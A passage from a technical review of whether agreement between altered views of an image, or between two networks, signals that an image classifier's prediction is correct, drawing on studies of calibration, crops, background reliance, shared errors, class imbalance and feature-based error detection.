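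The method learned the weights from about 2,000 labelled scans for each task. Le and colleagues measured the result with *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. DualTTA reduced this error from 0.239 to 0.109 for embolism and from 0.051 to 0.029 for bleeding.

These results are consistent with the collapse on the small images. DualTTA usually keeps the original class, can give harmful alterations little weight, and can always fall back on the original output. Its networks had also trained on altered scans. The study of small images chose the class by a plain average of the predictions for copies unlike the images its networks had trained on.

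Plain averaging had mixed effects on calibration in all three of the 2026 studies:

| Study | Network and task | Error before | Error after plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Embolism | 0.239 | 0.161 |
| Medeiros | ResNet-18, skin lesions | 0.196 | 0.039 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tissue-trained, TCGA-UT | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| Le and colleagues | Bleeding in the skull | 0.051 | 0.058 |
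| Chen and colleagues | General-purpose, TCGA-UT | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| Medeiros | Small convolutional network, blood cells | 0.011 | 0.136 |

In these examples, averaging helped the networks with the largest initial errors and harmed those already well calibrated. One reason is that averaging tends to lower confidence. If one view gives cat 0.9 and another gives dog 0.9, the average for each is 0.5. This corrects an overconfident network but makes a well-calibrated one underconfident, as Chen and colleagues observed on TCGA-UT.

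The gains from DualTTA also look smaller beside simpler methods. For bleeding, temperature scaling reached a calibration error of 0.032, which is hard to distinguish from DualTTA's 0.029 given the variation between training runs. Temperature scaling works just as well on the logarithms of the output probabilities as on the logits, so a hospital could apply it to a closed system without making any copies of the image, although Le and colleagues class it as a method that needs access to the network's internals.

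DualTTA's gain was largest for embolism, where temperature scaling did not help. But the embolism network was weak, scoring a random scan with an embolism above a random scan without one only 65% of the time. DualTTA lowered its Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, from 0.231 to 0.185. About 24% of the scans showed an embolism, so giving every patient a probability of 24% would do about as well, scoring about 0.18 without using the scans.

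Le and colleagues found that combining views did not systematically improve the networks' ability to separate scans with disease from scans without it. They did not test whether combining views helped rank correct predictions above wrong ones. A hospital would need that ranking to choose which results a radiologist should check.

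## Whether the new view still shows what the label names

When the prediction for a new view differs from the original one, the network may have made a mistake, or the new view may no longer show what the label names. For example, a photograph labeled "ox" in ImageNet may also show a barn, and "barn" is an ImageNet class too. If the network classifies the whole photograph as "ox" and a crop of the barn as "barn", both predictions are correct, but a check based on agreement would still flag "ox" as suspect.

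A crop can also show the right object without enough information to name it. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, points out that people use the surroundings to work out what a partly hidden object is. Janouskova and colleagues give the example of a spectacled bear with partly covered facial markings, which is hard to recognize without its background. Removing the background would make the cheetah in another of their photographs easier to identify, because it is standing in snow, which suggests a snow leopard.

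### How often a crop loses the object

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, measured how often random crops miss the labelled object. They took 100 crops from each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each crop covered between 8% and 100% of the picture, the standard range for training. About 8% of the crops did not touch the box around the object.

Only 23.5% of the crops had an *intersection over union* above 0.5 with the object's bounding box. This measure divides the area that the crop and the box share by the total area they cover together. A crop can score low and still show the object. For example, if the box fills a quarter of the image, the complete image scores 0.25.

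During training, a crop of the barn still carries the label "ox". To correct this, Yun and colleagues used a stronger classifier to score the classes in each cell of a 15-by-15 grid over every training image. Each crop then took its label, which could include several classes, from the cells it covered. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9%. Giving each whole image one new label from the stronger classifier brought no gain, so the improvement came from matching labels to crops and allowing more than one class.

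The Bayes example from the first section shows what lost objects do to an agreement check. There, the classifier was right on 80% of images, and a second view kept the label for 90% of correct predictions and 45% of wrong ones. Suppose that a fifth of the views now lose the object, whether or not the original prediction was right, and that the second prediction then never matches. The survival rates fall to 72% and 36%:

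| | No views lose the object | A fifth lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with a match | 81% | 65% |
| Correct, if the views match | 89% | 89% |
| Correct, if they do not | 42% | 64% |

Agreement is as strong a sign of a correct prediction as before, because a correct prediction is still twice as likely as a wrong one to pass the agreement check. Disagreement is now a much weaker sign of an error, since most of the rejected predictions are correct.

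### The best of 324 views

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how much the framing of an image affects its classification. They resized each image to 36 sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each size, they cut out a 224-pixel square around each of nine points and filled any empty space with black. This gave 324 views per image, from close-ups of a small detail to a tiny copy of the whole image in a black frame.

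An image counted as solved if the network labelled at least one view correctly. The table shows the share of ImageNet images solved, accepting either the original labels or a later corrected set.

| Network | Standard crop | Best of 36 views | Best of 324 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.8% | 89.7% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 82.6% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82.0% | 97.6% | 98.8% |

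The highest result, 98.91% for ViT-B/32, is an upper bound on what zooming could achieve, because picking the best view requires the true label. The same selection can't be made for a new, unlabeled image. Trying many views also raises the score by chance, since 324 different random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one 32.4% of the time. With 36 views, that chance is only 3.6% and the networks still do almost as well, although Taesiri and colleagues used the true labels to choose those 36 views too.

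The study does show that when the model mislabels an image, another crop of the same image often gets the right label. ResNet-50 mislabelled 17.0% of images with the standard crop, but only 1.4% had no correct view among the 324 tested, so about nine in ten of its mistakes had at least one. The *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) project page gives the example of a mallard at the bottom of a picture. The centre crop leads to a wrong label, while crops from the lower part lead to the right one.

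Finding the right answer among the wrong ones is harder. Taesiri and colleagues show a ResNet-50's answers for 36 views of a picture labelled "stethoscope". The model answered "stethoscope" for 15 views and a breed of dog for 13, probably because the picture also contains a dog. Its highest probability was 99% for "stethoscope" and 97% for "Chihuahua". Someone who didn't have the label could not tell from the disagreement which answer the label names.

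Without knowing the label, a user can take the most confident answer from any zoomed-in view or average the probabilities over those views. The table compares these two rules on ImageNet, using only the original labels, and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs collected because networks misclassify them.

| Network and test set | Standard crop | Most confident view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 75.8% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
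| CLIP, ImageNet | 75.0% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-A | 9.6% | 24.7% | 14.3% |
| CLIP, ImageNet-A | 71.3% | 76.6% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet, trusting the most confident view made both networks worse. Neither rule brought ViT-B/32 close to the 97.2% it could reach on the same labels with the best view.

On ImageNet-A, the most confident view was better than the standard crop for both networks. Images in this dataset tend to contain more objects than ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the labelled object is usually near the centre. ResNet-50 solved 46% of the images using views around the central point, but only 21% to 28% using views around each of the other eight points. Zooming in removes distracting objects from these images, but on ordinary photographs it more often removes something useful.

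### When the crop and the full picture disagree

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Segment to Recognize Robustly*, an early version of their paper on context, trained one network on full images and another on the objects alone. They report the accuracy of each network and the share of images on which at least one of them was right. From these averages, one can calculate how often only one network was right:

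| Dataset | Both right | Only object network right | Only full-image network right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 84.2% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| FungiTastic (mushrooms) | 33.9% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 46.4% |
| Spawrious | 38.6% | 56.8% | 0.1% | 4.5% |

The mushroom figures give every species equal weight, however many photographs it has. For dogs and mushrooms, when exactly one network is right, it is about equally likely to be either one. On Spawrious, where the test images put each breed of dog on an unfamiliar background, the correct one is almost always the network that sees only the dog. A disagreement looks the same in all three cases, so a user needs to know whether the new pictures have the same kinds of background as the training pictures.

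The 2025 method of Janouskova and colleagues ranks crops by the classifier's confidence times an *objectness* score. To choose between the best crop and the full image, it multiplies the confidence in the full image by the highest objectness score in the picture, then uses the answer with the larger product.

Two pictures classified by CLIP illustrate the problem. CLIP labelled a crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labelled the full picture "car" with 80%. It recognized an apple in a crop with 99% confidence, but labelled the full picture "tennis ball" with 89%. The rule chose the right label both times.

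The next table shows its accuracy for ConvNeXt and SigLIP2. ObjectNet contains images of household objects in unusual positions and settings. The last row covers images of animals against backgrounds where they rarely appear.

| Test set | ConvNeXt: full / crop / rule | SigLIP2: full / crop / rule |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 / 82.2 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 77.2 / 82.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 / 30.0 / 25.6 | 60.9 / 64.6 / 65.9 |
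| ObjectNet | 25.7 / 39.3 / 37.9 | 60.7 / 59.4 / 64.0 |
| Animals, rare backgrounds | 71.6 / 77.6 / 77.7 | 82.4 / 83.0 / 84.3 |

The rule was more accurate than the full image alone in every test except those on Hard ImageNet, where the object search did badly. There, it left ConvNeXt's accuracy unchanged and lowered SigLIP2's by 1.3 points. Janouskova and colleagues attribute part of the gain on ordinary images to the general benefit of combining two predictions.

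Choosing crops by confidence alone, without the objectness scores, gave lower accuracy on every dataset, because the most confident crop was sometimes incomplete or zoomed in too far. This fits the poor results from using the most confident view on ImageNet.

Searching without class names also seems to work better than searching for the classifier's own guesses. An earlier method, Guided Cropping, prompts a detector with CLIP's most probable classes. It raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.1 points on ImageNet and 2.6 on ImageNet-A. The newer rule raised accuracy by 2.5 and 9.6 points, though the starting accuracies differed slightly. Part of this advantage may come from using the full image as well as the crop.

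Some of the benefit of cropping comes from enlarging the object rather than from removing a misleading background. On ObjectNet, cutting off the edges of each picture raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 25.7% to 37.5%, nearly as much as searching for the object did. On ImageNet-A, the same cut raised accuracy only to 13.8%, while the search raised it to 30.0%.

The best size also depends on the network. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre of ImageNet-A and ObjectNet pictures helped the networks trained on ImageNet, but that CLIP did worse when they zoomed in or out. Between 1.2% and 3% of sketches could be classified correctly only in zoomed-out views, which show the whole outline. A check that always uses a tight crop would reject correct predictions for such pictures, as STCert did before Lee and Vijayan widened its crops.

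### Shifts of a single pixel

Even a view that keeps the whole object can change the label. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, an early study of this problem, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel, a change people cannot see. In one test, they took a random square from each picture and moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank the picture, placed it in a black frame and moved it within the frame.

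The moving square changed the predicted class for 6% to 7% of pictures on three networks from PyTorch, a widely used software library. The black frame changed it for 18% to 20%. The rate was nearly 30% for one network from another library.

This happens partly because convolutional networks shrink an image as they process it. A layer slides a small pattern detector across the image, and the detector's responses move when the object moves. But many layers keep only every second response to save computation. If a detector responds only when an ear is exactly in the middle of its window, a one-pixel shift can move that response to a position the layer skips. After many such layers, the output can change considerably. For one of the tested networks, only about one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the output unchanged.

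Azulay and Weiss argue that training on randomly placed crops teaches a network to ignore shifts only in pictures similar to those in the training set, which would explain why the black frames did more harm. Blurring the responses before a layer subsamples them also helps, but they found that neither remedy was enough.

These figures describe networks from the 2010s, but the newer models that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested in 2025 were also sensitive to small shifts.

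The answer for any single crop therefore depends partly on where its edges happen to fall. A user can reduce this effect by taking several crops with slightly different borders, as ToT does.

### Agreement without the object

The opposite failure occurs when a view no longer shows the object but the network repeats its answer. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in eight sets of plant images, most of them agricultural. They trained four convolutional networks on full images, then tested them on 20-pixel-wide patches taken from the corners and centre and enlarged to the normal input size. Most of the patches showed mainly soil, sky or other background. The table gives average accuracies for six of the datasets.

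| Dataset | Classes | Full images | Patches | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 92.2% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 93.4% | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 68.1% | 51.7% | 11.1% |
| Cassava | 5 | 71.3% | 33.6% | 20.0% |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 87.5% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| Oxford 102 (flowers) | 102 | 86.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Some of these results arise because a network that gets no useful information from a patch may always predict the same class, which will often be right if that class is common. Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal numbers of images from each class. Accuracy fell to about chance on the DeepWeeds patches and, for two of the four networks, on WeedCrop.

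OpenSprayer, a dataset of photographs used to decide where to spray weeds, gave the most robust result. All four networks stayed above chance after the classes were made equal in size, so its backgrounds do carry information about the label. The original averages also imply that a patch and the full image were both classified correctly in at least 64% of cases.

Either explanation is a problem for an agreement check. If the network falls back on a common class, it can give the same answer for a patch of soil and for a full picture that it misreads. If it recognizes the field rather than the weed, the field can cause the same mistake in both views. Agreement from falling back on a common class is most likely when there are few classes. With 102 kinds of flower, the network almost never classified the patches correctly.

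The study is limited because some patches, especially those from the centre, contained part of the plant. It also tested only convolutional networks and measured accuracy rather than agreement.

On ImageNet, the background alone is a weaker but still useful clue. Taesiri and colleagues covered the box around the main object and found that ResNet-50 still named the object correctly in about 10% of images, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes. Ordinary training encourages this reliance on background, since a crop that misses the ox is still labeled "ox".

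### Confident answers from a few pixels

A network may not need a recognizable background either. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) removed pixels from CIFAR-10 images one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its predicted class. They stopped when 5% of the pixels were left, about 51 of 1,024.

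A ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of these nearly empty pictures and 95.2% of full ones, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the nearly empty ones. Four people labeled such pictures correctly only 19.2% of the time. Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

The procedure looks for pixels that preserve the prediction, which makes the result less surprising. When the researchers kept a random 5% of pixels instead, accuracy fell to chance. But new networks trained and tested only on the selected pixels were almost as accurate as ordinary networks on full images. This suggests that the selected pixels carry real information about the class, though their positions may also reveal the original prediction.

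Wrong predictions needed fewer pixels than correct ones to reach the same confidence. Networks usually assign lower confidence to their wrong predictions, so one would expect those to need more pixels. The result also conflicts with the idea that stable predictions are more often right, because here the wrong predictions stayed the same under heavier masking.

The difference arises because this masking, unlike a mirror flip or a blur, keeps the parts of the image that support the classifier's original prediction.

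A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different starting point, correctly classified only 25.8% of the images that the first had reduced to a selected 5% of their pixels.

The same problem appears in larger photographs. An Inception v3 network needed only 9% of an ImageNet picture, on average, to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels were often near the edges. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and in one of a giant panda, they included bamboo. A wider crop of either picture could restore the pixels the network relies on, so agreement would not show that the network had recognized the pizza or the panda.

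### Separate models for the object and the background

One way to find out what a classifier bases its answer on is to train separate networks on the object and on its surroundings. Janouskova and colleagues did this for Hard ImageNet in 2024 and also collected a second test set with unusual backgrounds. The table gives accuracies when the dataset's own outlines are used to separate the object from the background.

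| Network | Typical backgrounds | Unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 97.3% | 80.9% |
| Object only | 98.0% | 88.2% |
| Background only | 95.3% | 78.2% |
| Object and background combined | 98.6% | 90.6% |

When backgrounds are typical, a network given only the background is almost as accurate as one given the full image. Predictions from the full image and its background would therefore often agree, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the object supports the label.

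The background network does surprisingly well even in unusual settings. Janouskova and colleagues suggest this is because the blank area has the shape of the missing object. On Stanford Dogs, a network given only the background and the dog's silhouette classified the breed correctly 50.8% of the time. Masking a rectangle around the dog instead hides its outline, and accuracy fell. A test for reliance on background should therefore hide the outline as well as the object.

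Combining the object and background networks helps only when the background is a useful guide. On Spawrious, each background pointed to the wrong breed, so the background network was right on only 2.4% of images, far below chance. The object network alone was right on 95.4%, and adding the background network lowered accuracy to 88.4%.

Separate predictions can still show a user when an answer depends on the wrong part of the picture. In one photograph of a mushroom, the full-image network and the background network both predicted the correct species with high confidence. They probably relied on a hand in the picture, since the training set included a photograph from another year with a similar hand and viewpoint. Janouskova and colleagues advise against eating a mushroom when the object network's confidence is low, even if the other two networks' confidence is high.

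## Whether the two predictions share the same errors

Agreement is strong evidence only if the second prediction would rarely repeat a mistake in the first. Suppose two predictions are each right on 80% of images, with 1,000 possible classes. Suppose also that, within each class, the two make mistakes independently and their mistakes are spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes. Both are then right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%. When both are wrong, they pick the same class one time in 999, which is about 4 in 100,000 images overall. More than 99.99% of matching predictions would therefore be right.

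In practice, classifiers mostly confuse similar classes. If all mistakes on a given class went to the same wrong class, the two predictions would match on all 4% of images that both get wrong, and 94% of matched predictions would be right. STCert with blank backgrounds certified a wrong answer on about 6% of Mixed_10 images, roughly 1,500 times the rate in the ideal case.

### What the co-training bound requires

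When independence holds, disagreement can give an upper limit on the error rate without any labels. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proved this for *co-training*, a way of learning from unlabelled data with two rules that each use a different part of every example. To classify a web page, one rule might use the words on the page and the other the words in links that point to it.

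Take all the cases in which the second rule answers "dog", and let d be the share in which the first rule answers something else. If d is below one half for every class, and there are enough examples to ignore sampling error, then

P(first rule wrong | dog) ≤ d / (1 − 2d)

So if the rules disagree on 10% of these cases, the first rule is wrong on at most 12.5% of dogs.

The proof uses independence to infer mistakes from disagreements. The first rule is just as likely to fail on a real dog when the second answers "dog" as when it does not. So when the second correctly answers "dog", the two disagree at the first rule's full error rate on dogs. Some of the second rule's "dog" answers are wrong, so the proof divides d by the share that are right, which is at least 1 − 2d.

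The theorem determines the classes only up to a consistent renaming. Two rules that both swapped "cat" and "dog" would agree perfectly, so a user still needs a few labelled examples to match each class to its correct name.

Dasgupta and colleagues describe their independence assumption as "at best only approximately true in practice". It fails badly when both views pass through the same network. Suppose 20% of a set of dog photographs show huskies, and the network labels every husky a wolf and every other dog correctly, whichever view it sees. The two predictions never disagree, so the formula gives an error rate of zero, although the network is wrong on 20% of the photographs.

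The two predictions tend to share errors for two reasons. Both views come from one photograph, so they have the same pose, light and often the same misleading background. Both also pass through the same weights, so a network that confuses huskies with wolves can do so on both views. Using a different network for the second view can reduce only the errors shared because of the weights.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, examine the first cause in systems that decide whether a robot may act near people. They point out that two identical answers could come from two photographs or from one photograph processed twice, and that the two cases can't be distinguished from the answers alone. Their method therefore needs a record of each output's source. It groups outputs by source, keeps only the weakest support in each group, and adds up the support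 across groups. Copying every output up to eight times changed none of its 720 decisions for any model tested.

Repeated processing can still improve a prediction. In four of 12 tests on handwritten digits, counting copied outputs as separate sources gave better probabilities on average but ranked the predictions less well for deciding which to accept. Averaging over many crops can also improve the probabilities, but agreement among ten crops of one photograph is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate photographs.

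### How often different networks fail together

Networks tend to fail on the same images, which limits how much a second network helps. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compared 66 ImageNet networks, or 2,145 pairs, with an average accuracy of 75.6%. If two networks with that accuracy made independent errors, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 63% of images. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), the measured figure was about 25 percentage points higher.

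For two networks of average accuracy, this means that exactly one is right on about 12% of images and both are wrong on about 18%. When the first is wrong, the second is therefore also wrong about three-quarters of the time, compared with a quarter if their errors were independent. This includes cases where the two give different wrong answers, which an agreement check would still flag, so the second network repeats the first's wrong answer at most three-quarters of the time.

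A common measure of this overlap is *error consistency*, which *LAION-C* (2025) explains as the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of images on which both predictions are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected from their accuracies alone. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. The figures above give a κ of about 0.68.

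*Beyond accuracy* (2020) measured error consistency for sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and found that it was higher between networks than between people. Errors overlapped most between networks of the same family, such as two ResNets, but the overlap between families was also very high.

The accuracy of the second network matters too. Among pairs of the 66 networks, the less accurate network was right and the better one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and for about three-quarters of the pairs, on fewer than 5%. A less accurate second network can still expose an error by making a different one, but it will seldom give the right answer when the better one is wrong.

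Whether two networks make the same errors seems to depend more on their training data than on their design. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose pictures have the textures of paintings. Their errors overlapped less than those of two networks with different designs, both trained on ordinary ImageNet. The paper's explanation is that any sufficiently flexible network will learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures. Consistent with this, a vision transformer's errors were closer to those of a ResNet-50 than to those of BagNet-9, which can use only tiny patches of an image.

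So someone choosing a second network should probably look first for one trained on different images. But these experiments used older networks, and a network trained on unusual data may be less accurate and so reject more correct predictions.

A second network and a second view may also fail on the same images. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures and on photographs of those pictures shown on a screen or printed. They call a mistake *persistent* if the network gives the same wrong class both times and *changed* if it gives a different wrong class. Mistakes that other model families also made on the original picture persisted 61% of the time, compared with 27% for other mistakes.

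This is only an association, but it has a plausible cause. If a picture resembles the wrong class, or its label is doubtful, many networks will give the same wrong answer and a new photograph will change little. Passing both checks would then be weaker evidence than the two pass rates suggest.

### A second network on attacked images

The largest reported benefit of a second network comes from images that Lee and Vijayan altered to fool the first one. They applied AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that make tiny changes to pixels, to every Mixed_10 image, which reduced the accuracy of all six networks to zero. They then ran STCert on the wrong answers, using each network in turn to classify the crop.

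The table shows the share of attacked images that STCert flagged, either because the second prediction differed or because the detector found no matching region. The last column shows the share of ordinary images that had no match when the same network classified a crop with a blank background.

| First network | Attacked, same network on crop | Attacked, different network on crop | Ordinary, same network on crop |
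|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 22% | 77–88% | 29% |
| ResNeXt101 | 34% | 71–83% | 22% |
| ResNet18 | 37% | 72–86% | 26% |
| ResNet50 | 49% | 72–83% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 | 51% | 81–89% | 24% |
| ViT | 88% | 91–92% | 27% |

For ResNet18, the share of attacked images flagged rose from 37% to 80% when ResNet50 classified the crop instead, and to 86% when the ViT did. Lee and Vijayan give two reasons for the low rates with a single network. The attack often changes the label to another class in the same broad category, so the detector still finds the object. The crop also still contains the altered pixels, which were designed to fool that network.

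The second reason limits what the result shows about ordinary mistakes. The attacker tuned the changes to ResNet18, so there is no particular reason to expect the same error from ResNet50. Ordinary mistakes may come from awkward poses or biases in the training pictures, which affect both networks alike. The jump from 37% to 80% therefore mainly measures how poorly the attack transfers to another network.

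The ViT is an exception. It flagged 88% of the attacks on itself, almost as many as the other networks did, so a second network could add little.

ResNet18 flagged 37% of attacked images, but this looks much less useful given that 26% of ordinary images also had no match. VGG19 flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of ordinary ones. These comparisons are rough because the attack tests may have used a different kind of crop, and some of the unmatched ordinary images were misclassified ones that the check should reject.

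The baseline rate of disagreement is probably higher with two networks. Two average networks from the group of 66 would disagree on at least 12% of ordinary images even without cropping, because one would be right and the other wrong. Lee and Vijayan report that pairs of networks still confirmed correct answers on ordinary images, so the check remains usable. But the 80% detection rate is hard to judge without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

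STCert was also tested on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered images that networks of this kind mostly misclassify. It reportedly detected about half of these images and certified the rest.

### Stable wrong answers on retinal scans

Kalita and Singh found the clearest cases of mistakes that persist across altered copies of an image in OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans with four classes: normal, drusen (small deposits under the retina), and two diseases that affect the central retina. A ResNet-18 with frozen ImageNet features classified only 62.9% of the test scans correctly, but its prediction stayed the same on 91.3% of the altered copies.

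We can infer from these two numbers that the wrong predictions were stable too. One of the six changes, the two-degree rotation, had no effect on such small images, and stability across the other five was about 89.6%. Even if every correct prediction stayed the same under all five, the wrong ones must have stayed the same at least 72% of the time.

One possible explanation is that features learned from everyday photographs are stable but unsuited to retinal images. Kalita and Singh tested this by changing how the network learned. They tracked its accuracy minus its mean consistency score, which was −0.301 for the frozen network. A large negative difference means that many wrong predictions were stable.

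Training the final layer for longer left the gap at −0.310. Retraining the whole network raised accuracy to 74.2% and narrowed the gap to −0.156. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on retinal scans reached 75.3% accuracy, but its gap was −0.206 and its label stability was even higher (95.3%). Unsuitable features cannot be the whole explanation, since this last network was never trained on everyday photographs.

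Differences in class frequencies between the training and test sets explain more. In the training scans, 47.2% were normal and only 8.0% showed drusen, while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. Training had therefore biased the networks against predicting drusen. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of scans with drusen, and its wrong predictions for these scans were as stable as its other predictions. On validation scans with the same class frequencies as the training set, the network's gap shrank to −0.128.

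Such a bias is hard for views to expose because it favours the common classes in every copy of the image. A standard correction removes it by adding a constant to each class's logit:

new logit = old logit + ln(class frequency in use / class frequency in training)

For drusen, the constant is ln(0.25 / 0.080), or about 1.14, and for normal scans it is about −0.64. Together they multiply the odds of drusen against normal by 5.9, so a scan with probabilities of 0.80 for normal and 0.20 for drusen would change from "normal" to "drusen".

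Across all 33 runs of convolutional networks on these scans, the correction reduced the average gap from −0.264 to −0.162, or by about 40%. The share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%. This version used the true class frequencies of the test set, which a hospital may not know. Estimating them from unlabelled scans closed only about 15% of the gap. Kalita and Singh do not explain the remainder.

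To confirm that class frequencies can cause stable mistakes, they recreated the problem on CIFAR-10 by removing most of the bird and cat pictures from the training set of a frozen ResNet-18. They then tested the network on equal numbers of all ten classes.

| Bird and cat pictures kept | Birds and cats recognised | Their label stability | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 87% | −0.060 | −0.060 |
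| 10% | 48% | 81% | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 9% | 82% | −0.175 | −0.083 |

With 2% of the pictures left, the network misclassified nine in ten birds and cats, but the stability of its answers for them had fallen by only five points. The correction removed about 80% of the increase in the gap, a better result than on the retinal scans.

A second network trained on the same unbalanced images would probably share this bias. Comparing how often each class appears in the predictions with how often it should appear takes less computation than training a second network, and it can reveal a problem that checking agreement between views would miss.

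### A signal from the network's features

A detector can also look for confident errors by comparing an image with the training images instead of with altered copies of itself. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* does this with CANARY, a detector that uses the image's *features*, the numbers that a network computes just before its logits. ViT-B/16, for example, produces 768 features per image. The MSP reduces these to one number, so most small changes in the features barely affect it. Two images can have the same MSP even if only one has features typical of its predicted class.

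CANARY looks for the unusual one in four steps:

1. It collects the features of correctly classified training images and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most. These mainly separate the classes, which the MSP already reflects, so it removes them and keeps the remainder.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's remainder to the 100th-nearest remainder among training images of the predicted class.
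3. It converts the distance to a score s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie farther from their own class. It converts the MSP to a similar score, s_m.
4. It ranks predictions by w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with the weight w chosen on labelled validation images.

Suppose w is 0.8 and an image has an s_m of 0.60. If s_r is also 0.60, the combined score is 0.60. If s_r is 0.02, meaning that only 2% of correct images lie farther from their class, the combined score falls to about 0.30.

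The paper tested five ImageNet networks, each on 77 sets of difficult images, including noisy photographs, drawings and ImageNet-A. CANARY ranked predictions at least as well as the MSP in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and image set, measured by AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at the network's accuracy. Measured by AUROC, it did at least as well in 379 combinations and trailed by at most 0.0002 in the other six.

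The gains were also small. Average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for ViT-B/16, from 0.853 to 0.858 for ConvNeXt-B and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4. CANARY helped most where the MSP was weakest, and it helped more on natural images than on artificially damaged ones. It needs no extra run of the network and adds only about 50 microseconds per image.

The experiments also showed a redundancy like the one Kalita and Singh found for stability. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to all training images raised AUROC on ViT-B/16 by 5.6 points when distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the MSP. The comparison of 19 methods did not include agreement between views, so the results do not show whether adding it would improve CANARY.

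CANARY cannot catch a mistake when the image's features are typical of the wrong class. The missed drusen could be such a case if their features closely resemble those of normal retinas, but *A Canary in the Neural Mine* leaves medical images to future work.

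## Noisy and adversarial inputs

A network trained on unbalanced data is biased on every view of an image, but noise is part of the image itself, so a view can remove some of it.

Suppose the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 1.8 in two photographs. One is a clean picture of a cat. The other shows a dog, but grain from a poor camera sensor has added 2.5 to the cat logit's lead, and without it "dog" would be ahead by 0.7. A slight blur leaves the animal's outline intact but removes, say, 80% of the grain's effect. This reduces the cat logit's lead in the dog photograph by 2.0, so the prediction changes to "dog". The prediction for the cat photograph stays the same because there is little grain to remove.

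No score based on the original logits can distinguish these photographs, but a score based on the blurred copies can. Kalita and Singh's redundancy condition, under which agreement adds nothing, therefore does not hold here.

### Noise on small photographs

Kalita and Singh tested their consistency score on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 types of artificial corruption at five severity levels, using the 14 networks trained end to end on CIFAR-10. Over all corruptions together, the score had an AUROC of 0.828, just below the 0.835 of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). On networks with frozen features and a similar set of corrupted images, it was further behind (0.737 against 0.815).

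Results varied widely around the average. The consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise, but trailed it by about 0.04 on blurred images and was level with it or below it on weather effects and digital damage. On noisy images, the blurred copy was the best single view, reaching 0.878 on its own compared with 0.753 for the margin. Choosing the best of six views after the test slightly inflates that figure, although blur would be expected to work on noisy images.

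Adding stability measures to confidence measures helped most where the networks were most overconfident, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between benefit and overconfidence across the 19 kinds of damage. On the noisy images, the networks' mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38.

To combine the two kinds of measure, Kalita and Singh fitted a model on labelled examples. Its benefit on noisy images depended on which examples it had seen:

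| Examples used for fitting | Change in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other damage, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| Other damage, but no noise | +0.002 |

Without noisy examples, the gain almost vanished. For some other kinds of damage, a model fitted without examples of them lowered the AUROC, by 0.046 on blurred images and by 0.012 on digital damage.

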